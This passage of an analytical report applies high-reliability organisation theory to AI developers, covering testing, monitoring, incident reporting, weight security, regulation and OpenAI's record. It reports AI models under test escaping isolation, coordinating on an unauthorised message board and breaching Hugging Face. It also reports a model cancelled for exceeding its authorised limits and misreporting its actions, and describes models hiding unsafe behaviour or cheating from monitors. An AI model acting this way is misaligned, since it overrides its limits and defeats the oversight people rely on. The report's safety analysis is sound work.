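| A short, stable list of critical parts | Possible for routine hazards, but each new experiment may bring others | The product may change before anyone finishes the list |
| An authority that can refuse | Principal investigators may see it as a threat to academic freedom | It usually answers to an executive who needs the launch |
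| Inspection by peers | Qualified peers may be competing for the same discovery | Qualified peers often work for competitors |
| Shared liability | One university rarely pays for another's accident | A rival's accident may even bring in customers |
| Long memory | Students leave within a few years | Most staff may be new |

Growth alone can leave few employees who remember past accidents. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, half of its employees have been there for less than a year. Three years after an accident leads to a new rule, only one in eight employees remembers the accident. Teaching the story every year helps, but newcomers also need to know which current shortcuts resemble the one that caused it.

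The Navy is the only customer for its submarines, an advantage that neither a university nor a company can easily reproduce. A shipyard that resents SUBSAFE cannot sell the submarine to someone less demanding. A company that holds back a product because evidence is missing may lose the sale to a rival that requires less, unless a regulator or insurer demands the same evidence from both. Universities are closer to having a single customer, because many depend on the same few funders. A funder could pay for inspectors from other universities and make grants depend on correcting the problems they find.

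Some safeguards are simple enough for any organisation to adopt. It can give every waiver an expiry date and require a signature from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the project. The approval form can also show the original limit beside the current one, with the reason for each change. For example, an engineer asked to accept a little more erosion of a part would then see that the original design allowed none.

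## How do the lessons apply to AI developers?

Researchers first applied high-reliability theory to the organisations that use AI, and later to the companies that build it. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation, because powerful technology magnifies human mistakes.

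Dietterich's clearest example was face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alerts were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with this by having people check every alert. He opposed using the technology when an officer is confronting someone who may be armed, because the officer has no time to check.

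He also wanted AI systems to monitor the people around them for complacency and overconfidence, and to have the power to halt operations. This would extend stop-work authority to software. The idea is most reasonable where halting is safe, but it gives little protection when the fault is in the software itself.

By 2023, researchers were making a similar case about AI companies. Engineers understand reactors far better than developers understand their models, and reactors still have accidents. Proposals included a chief risk officer, an audit team that reports to the board, and evidence of safety before training begins.

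Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, support many HRO practices but, following Silbey, warn against treating culture as a component that managers can install. If a company tells every engineer to speak up about a dangerous launch, an objection will still change little unless leaders have already agreed to accept the delay. In experiments, appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when colleagues saw their dissent as an exercise. Kroll and colleagues think an official critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision.

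### What an HRO would expect at each stage

The stages of AI development roughly follow the research cycle, with a period of internal use before release.

| Stage | What might go wrong | Practice an HRO would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A new method makes models harder to monitor | Before starting, the team imagines that the project has failed and lists the reasons |
| Training | The model develops an ability or habit nobody can explain | Each anomaly has a named owner, and anyone on the project can pause the run |
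| Testing | The tests miss a dangerous ability | The testers do not report to the people responsible for the release |
| Internal use | The model damages or leaks the company's own systems | Staff report near misses, including actions that a safeguard blocked |
| Release | A deadline overrides a warning | Leaders write the release criteria before they see the results |
| Monitoring | Users find a harmful use that testers missed | A team investigates incidents and can restrict the model |

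Stop-work authority suits training especially well. Developers can save copies of a model as it trains, so they can pause a run and resume it later, though some computers sit idle in the meantime. In an early accident at OpenAI, researchers tidying up code reversed the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The model learned overnight to produce sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the run. Anyone who notices a problem like this at night should be able to pause the run without waking a manager for approval.

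Someone then has to be responsible for explaining the anomaly. That person could either find the cause by a set date or get someone outside the project to agree in writing that the run can continue without an explanation. Otherwise the team may get used to the anomaly, as NASA got used to eroded O-rings.

Testers need time and access as well as independence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. It also calls for testers to have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can hide an ability that a determined user could recover. Two teams of testers are not independent of each other if they both use questions that the model saw in training.

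Independent checking may be rare even in published safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), a pilot study, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an outside replication, audit or test of its main claim. Only one person classified the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

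Near misses during internal use are easy to ignore. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, tries to delete a company database and a permission setting blocks it. An engineer might move on because the safeguard worked, whereas an HRO would also ask why the agent tried to delete the database.

Software can log blocked actions automatically, so a developer depends less than a laboratory does on people's willingness to report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping activity logs for investigators. These would include the agent's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem. Public incident databases usually lack this text. The paper also cites a finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can teach them to hide it, much as punishing honest reports teaches staff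 to keep quiet.

Written criteria protect release decisions from the pressure of launch week. Under the European code, a developer sets measurable levels of risk, adds a safety margin for what its tests may have missed, and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable. But the developer chooses the levels itself, so they may be too lax.

Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent in site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is an "error budget". A service that aims to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can hold back new features until the service is stable. Executives can often overrule them, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The budget works largely because leaders commit to it in advance. It suits outages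 better than catastrophes, since no company should accept even one case of helping someone make a biological weapon.

A developer can restrict or withdraw a released model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights, so it needs stricter criteria for publishing them.

Monitoring also has to cover the people who check a model's work. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that plausible errors become part of the routine, while human reviewers may lack the time, evidence or authority to challenge them. A company could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them an answer with a known mistake.

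### How AI differs from older hazards

Developers understand their hazards much less well than the classic HROs did. Aviation engineers aim to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. Navaie argues that nobody can set a meaningful target like this for alignment, which lacks accident statistics, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions. This difference limits the HRO model's application to AI more than any other, because aircraft carrier crews recognised trouble by knowing what normal operation looked like.

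Even a large number of tests may prove little. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 tests, its developer can be about 95% confident that the rate of such answers is below 1 in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real use. At a million requests a day, the model could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

Developers may also change their software every week, while the technology on aircraft carriers changed slowly. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of breaking a safeguard unnoticed, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²). Automatic tests that catch nine in ten of these faults would reduce it to about 5%. Rapid change weakens the part of the HRO model that relies on long experience, but it makes constant checking more necessary. Some of that checking is easy with software, and a company can try an update on a few users and reverse it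 if something goes wrong.

AI developers need HRO practices more when they use a model internally, because outsiders cannot object to a model they don't know exists. The European code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market but allows lighter tests earlier. A model may therefore be writing the company's code, or helping to test other models, before anyone has fully assessed it. During that time, the company's staff may be the only people who can notice a problem.

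An AI system may also act on its own. Navaie warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, which an aircraft cannot do. This possibility weakens every practice that relies on inspection. Limits on what the system can do are also more necessary, because an agent can delete a file over a small misunderstanding. Kasneci and Kasneci would let agents carry out low-risk actions alone, but require human confirmation for medium-risk actions and independent verification for high-risk ones.

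Competition makes HRO practices more necessary but harder to sustain. The classic HROs risked losing permission to operate if they had a serious accident, while an AI developer that delays a release risks losing customers to a rival. Kroll and colleagues see signs of the haste that contributed to earlier disasters in talk of an "AI race", rapid product cycles and safety reviews without a veto. They also note that competition for staff can help, because leading experts can leave a company they think is careless.

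Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. Kroll and colleagues reject the view that AI is too new for traditional safety methods, and they think speculation about future AI distracts from risks in real systems. They point out that large internet platforms stay reliable despite being complex and constantly changing. This shows that software companies can learn HRO habits, but it is weaker evidence that they can prevent catastrophes. Outages are visible and expensive for the company, so engineers can learn from them and executives want to prevent them. When a model helps someone build a weapon, the developer may not find out, and most of the harm falls on other people.

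### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of security by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
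| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state cyber organisations, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same organisations, in their highest-priority operations |

The European code requires each developer to name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, which roughly matches RAND's level 3. The code does not name foreign governments, so a developer must consider them only if they are among the "other expected threat actors". A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

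Safety testing can conflict with protecting a model from theft. Testers may need to see the model's internal workings and use a version without safeguards, and every extra person or computer with that access gives a thief another way to steal it. Under the code, developers should protect the model during testing while giving testers adequate access. A developer could let outsiders test the model on its own premises, where they can study it but cannot take a copy.

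### Models as insider risks

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive proposed treating AI models themselves as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. The proposal, in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), does not assume that the models are malicious.

Nadella wants the controls on what a model can see and do to sit outside the model, where it cannot change them. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. No model should verify its own work. He supports using models to test one another, but warns that a company relying on this alone may end up with "nested black boxes".

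The European code's definition of insider threats similarly includes hostile operations by AI models, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

Comparing AI models with human insiders is useful for deciding how much access to give a model. A company that would not let a new employee delete customer records alone should not let a new model do so either. The comparison works less well for independent checks, because copies of one model are likely to share the same faults and so miss problems that a second employee might notice. Nadella therefore wants companies to use different models, although these may still share weaknesses if they were trained on similar data.

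The emergency brake also needs planning. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the records in two places, so the company has to design a safe way to stop the agent before it starts work. Nadella wrote mainly about companies that use models, but the same controls would suit developers, whose agents may have access to the code and weights of the next model.

### What laws and codes require

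The European code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code includes a measure on "healthy risk culture". Its suggested signs of one include:

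- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- Anonymous surveys find that people are comfortable raising concerns.
- People use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who reports a serious risk to the authorities.

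These are only examples, and a developer can choose other evidence. The code is more prescriptive about structure. A large company can satisfy the code's measure on responsibilities by filling four roles. A board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages risk. The executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. At least one executive who does not run research or products supports and monitors that risk management. A head of audit or someone similar reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate. The monitoring executive is similar to an independent safety authority but does not automatically get a veto.

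California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

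| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in early December 2026 | Voluntary | In force | Not yet in force, but registration is open |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office called DIGIT |

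The RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

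The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), theft of weights counts as an incident under the RAISE Act if it results in death or injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone may go unreported, although that is when a warning would be most useful. The European code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, whether or not it has injured anyone. It also asks them to include relevant patterns of near misses in their incident reports, but has no separate system for reporting near misses.

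New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. This may encourage companies to be frank, as confidential grades do in the American nuclear industry, but it prevents outsiders from checking how the state responds. Other developers will learn from the reports only if officials pass on the lessons. The European code states that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay reporting.

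SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in another team who sees the same danger may have to rely on more general employment law. In New York, general labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

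The chairs who drafted the European chapter thought that existing EU whistleblower protections were too limited and recommended a dedicated channel for reporting to the AI Office. The Commission opened one in November 2025. But whistleblowing is a last resort, and a company that depends on it has already failed to act on an internal warning.

Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as the most effective measure, with 70% to 91% agreeing across different types of risk. The survey measured opinion, so it does not show how many incidents reporting would prevent.

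### Should developers have to prove their safety culture?

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed going further than these laws by requiring developers of high-risk AI to show a regulator that they keep each major risk below a set limit. Its illustrative limit for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. As part of this, a developer might have to provide evidence of its safety culture or score well enough in an independent assessment.

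The proposed assessment is modelled on the IAEA's reviews of nuclear plants. Outside experts would watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine how the organisation had made past decisions. The assessment would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to proceed, as SUBSAFE does with shipyards.

The numerical limits would be hard to apply, for the reasons Navaie gives. Nobody has shown that a culture score predicts catastrophes, and staff may hide problems from an assessor if their company must pass the assessment to launch a model. Barkett and colleagues also warn that organisations can comply fully with their safety processes and still cause a disaster. The assessment is therefore better as an additional check than as proof that a model is safe.

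*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check whether a company searches for hidden faults, not only whether it has safety policies. There are still few qualified auditors, but other industries developed testing companies once there was enough demand.

An auditor could choose 20 warnings from the past year and trace who investigated each one, how long that took and whether the warning delayed a launch. The auditor should find some of the warnings by talking to staff privately, because a company that ignores warnings may not have written them down.

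## What does the record of AI developers show?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to his team, which was working on how to control AI much more capable than today's. According to Lawfare, Leike also wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved it almost as soon as he and co-founder Ilya Sutskever left.

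Anyone with OpenAI's computer usage logs could check the complaint about computing power, but the charge about culture is much harder to check from outside. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety were "being increasingly marginalized", but the accounts of two people who left unhappy don't establish what everyone who stayed thought. Two years later, OpenAI published better evidence, a list of the warnings its staff had seen before a serious incident.

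### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe what OpenAI staff had noticed beforehand.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
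|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents going online without permission | Leaders handling the alarm of 5 July still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders to an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
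| 19 July | Another security alarm went off | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The first sighting came more than six weeks before the intrusion, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intruder first and announced the breach on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and made this public a day later.

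One team at OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the internet, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May". OpenAI says in the technical report that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Part of the reason, according to OpenAI, was that the behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it took expertise from several specialist teams. In August OpenAI was still reviewing why the response had fallen short.

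The company also had automated monitors that might have caught the problem. It was already using them to read models' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that judgment in hindsight, after investigators had used what they learned from the incident to improve their monitoring methods.

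The decision of 27 June is the hardest to assess, because OpenAI does not explain it. The agents were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws, so responders who traced suspicious activity to it may have thought the test was working as intended. If so, they made the mistake NASA made when it classed the foam strike on Columbia as "almost in-family". Stopping would have meant some lost computing time and a delay.

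On 5 July the responders quickly took the damaged service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they treated the event mainly as a fault in that software, and the tests restarted before anyone in charge understood why the agents were working together. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and were online again. High-reliability organisations try to explain an anomaly before they resume work, and the two-day pause left little time to do so.

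OpenAI says in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post of the same day, it goes further and says they "should have", which concedes that staff had enough information to act.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Automated alarms now page researchers and security engineers when a monitor flags a model's actions as dangerous. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

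The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as the Navy's SUBSAFE programme does. The alarm of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule the responders would have had to pause the test, but only if somebody had classed the alarm as severe. That classification could be the weak point, because OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August and unfamiliar behaviour is the hardest to grade.

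The company also accepted some disruption to its work. It paused a major form of training on the models it was preparing for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Outside pressure may have contributed to these decisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena that week, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

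### An outside investigation with limits

OpenAI invited METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR said that OpenAI's cooperation "sets an excellent precedent". *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) also credits OpenAI for the invitation, but describes how little the three investigators could do in six days.

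The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. Reading each for only ten minutes would have taken about 217 hours, or 12 hours a day for six days for all three. They relied heavily on an OpenAI model to do the reading, but it was one of the two models involved in the incident and therefore a poor independent check. They did not get access to the unreleased model that had powered most of the agents.

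OpenAI also chose the dates that outsiders could study. Jackson and Ford say the period began on 26 June and Forlini says 7 July, but all three say it ended on 13 July. Either way, it excluded the warning in late May and the alarm of 19 July. Outsiders learned a good deal about what the agents did, but they therefore have only OpenAI's account of why the May warning went no further.

### A resignation over trial and error

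David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that autumn after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's framework for assessing dangerous abilities and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He explained his decision on 3 October in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

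OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson granted that the company had thrived this way, but wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026), so that one person's mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster.

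*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company added that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

Robinson's objection to trial and error matches one of Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organisation. Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that small failures in weaker systems teach developers things they could not have predicted, which is reasonable as long as the failures stay small and reversible. Slower launches alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. More cautious testing might have prevented it.

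His comparison with nuclear power is limited because developers understand their models much less than engineers understand reactors. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, reports that Robinson had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. This point is narrower and easier to act on. People with that background might not understand a language model, but they would know how to hand a warning from one team to another and how to approve a restart, which OpenAI's staff got wrong in May and July.

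The same account describes a later failure, after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. A monitor raised an alarm during a training run, but the system did not shut the model down, and somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If the new 30-minute rule applied, the response took five times as long as allowed. The account does not give the alarm's severity or date, so the rule may not have applied. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how long its staff take to answer severe alarms.

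### Three disputed dismissals

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had also been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

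The three replied in a joint letter on 8 October, denying that they had leaked concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its newest model or acted improperly in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT staff had not removed it despite her request.

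Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, since details of how it monitors a model could help someone evade the monitors. An employee who breaks a clear and workable rule about such information deserves discipline, whatever team they belong to. Reason's questions for a just culture would start with the rule. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether Korbak had written instructions on what he could tell METR. It is also unclear whether Wang read messages she had no reason to read or simply kept access that the company had failed to remove.

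The effect on reporting depends more on what colleagues believe than on the truth. The letter describes current staff as "afraid to speak". Its writers have an interest in saying so, but people who see safety staff escorted out without a clear explanation have to guess what led to it, and some will guess that it was talking to outsiders. Suppose four people notice a problem and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 6% (0.5⁴). If fear halves each person's chance of reporting, the chance that nobody does rises to about 32% (0.75⁴).

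OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica, according to KFGO. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI may have been justified each time, and confidentiality may limit what it can say about individuals. It could still tell staff exactly what they may share with an outside auditor, and let someone outside management review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern.

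Letters and essays by former employees are a biased sample, because satisfied employees rarely write them. An anonymous survey of current staff, which the European code lists as one sign of a healthy risk culture, would cover both satisfied and dissatisfied employees. It would work best if an outside body ran it, asked staff what happened the last time someone raised a concern, and published the results.

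### Evidence in the companies' favour

Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because internal tests had raised concerns about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and accurately reported what it had done, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering these points, Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026).

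OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than a policy document because the company gave up a model it expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). NASA's managers faced a similar choice before Challenger and launched. It is less clear how OpenAI chose its standard. Requiring each model to do at least as well as the last one guards against gradual decline, but it does not show that the last one was safe enough. It would also help to know whether the company set the standard before it saw the results.

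OpenAI has also given a prominent critic a formal role. In September Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at the company, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions, according to 华尔街见闻. When he joined, he warned of a real risk that AI would cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. The committee formally resembles an independent safety authority, but outsiders will be able to judge it better once it has refused something the company's executives wanted.

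In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported. Three such disclosures within a few weeks, counting OpenAI's, suggest a problem across the industry, although Anthropic and Meta may have looked harder, or felt freer to speak, after OpenAI went first. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they admit would be a mistake because, as with Edmondson's hospital units, a company that admits none may be the safest or just the least open.

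Anthropic has also published unwelcome test results. In its February 2026 safety report on a new model, it reported "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" (Tech Brew, 2026). This disclosure is evidence of candour, but a developer can describe a risk accurately and still accept too much of it.

### Do AI developers show normalisation of deviance?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are drifting towards failure in the way Vaughan described at NASA. They identified four mechanisms in three disasters (the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019) and looked for the same mechanisms in AI development.

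The Boeing case is the closest to AI, because it involved software and self-assessment. Boeing updated an old aircraft, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new one, and added software that could push the nose down. During development, its engineers gave the software more power and let it depend on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

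The evidence for the four mechanisms at AI developers is uneven:

| Mechanism | What is documented | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Intense commercial and national competition | That people urging caution now have to prove a launch unsafe |
| False assurance from past success | Models can pass tests and still behave badly in ways the tests did not cover | That developers treat earlier safe releases as proof about the next model |
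| Structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps warnings from decision-makers | OpenAI's leaders did not know the significance of what one team had seen | That this is common across the industry |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Developers largely write, run and enforce their own safety policies | That oversight used to be stronger |

Competition is easier to document than its effect on particular decisions. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted, but they mainly cite general works on AI races, including a theoretical model from 2016 and a book from 2014. None of these works could include evidence from a launch decision at a present-day developer. Robinson's description of a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" supports their claim, while the cancelled launch is a case in which caution won.

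Structural secrecy has the best support, and Barkett and colleagues could have made a stronger case for it. They cite the departures of safety researchers as evidence for it but use the Hugging Face incident to illustrate false assurance, when the incident fits structural secrecy much better. A team had relevant information in late May that the leaders who dealt with the outage in July lacked. The information seems not to have passed from one team to another at OpenAI, whereas NASA lost contradictory data as summaries moved up the hierarchy.

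"Erosion" is probably the wrong word for the last mechanism. The Federal Aviation Administration had decades of authority over Boeing to lose, whereas Barkett and colleagues themselves call the oversight of AI "embryonic". Developers largely assess themselves, which is a serious weakness. But new duties in Europe, California and New York are expanding formal oversight, although AI may be growing faster.

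It can also be hard to say what counts as deviance in AI development, which has few settled standards. Vaughan's engineers departed from a written standard, since the shuttle's design allowed no erosion of the O-rings. The isolation of OpenAI's tests is an exception. Agents went online without permission, and on 27 June staff who knew about some of the unauthorised activity let the test continue. That resembles the start of Vaughan's cycle, but it lasted weeks rather than years, and there is no sign that anybody raised the official limit to fit the new behaviour.

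The argument's main weakness is its choice of cases. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had succeeded, while Barkett and colleagues chose three that had failed and say they did so because investigators had documented the failures so thoroughly. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster. Estimating that would require knowing how many safe organisations have the same features.

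Suppose that 5% of companies in hazardous industries go on to have a disaster, and that 90% of those companies showed all four mechanisms beforehand. If 80% of the other companies also show all four, a company that shows them has about a 5.6% risk of disaster, barely above the 5% average. If only 20% of the others do, the risk is about 19%. Nobody has measured how many companies show all four without having a disaster, but the review of five industries that Barkett and colleagues cite suggests the share could be high.

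They write that the departures, the changing safety policies and the gap between test results and real use are consistent with drift, but also with organisations "learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They add that "consistency is not proof". They also note that AI developers are more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough while the structure stays the same.

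To test whether companies are learning or normalising deviance, they propose studying how developers revise their published safety policies. Companies that are learning should revise their policies after new safety information and keep or tighten the limits, while those normalising deviance should loosen them after competitors' moves. Researchers could ask reviewers who do not know the dates to mark each change as stricter or looser, then compare the results with a calendar of incidents and rival launches.

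To tell whether a company revised a safety rule because of competition or because it had learned something, researchers would need to look at the content of the change and the reason the company gave. Timing alone would not be enough. If rivals release an important model every month, every revision will come within a month of a launch, whatever caused it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be a good one to track, since the company introduced it after an incident and it is stricter than what came before, as we would expect if the company were learning. If a later version allowed two hours, researchers could ask whether OpenAI had evidence that the extra time was safe, or whether too many pauses had been delaying its launches.
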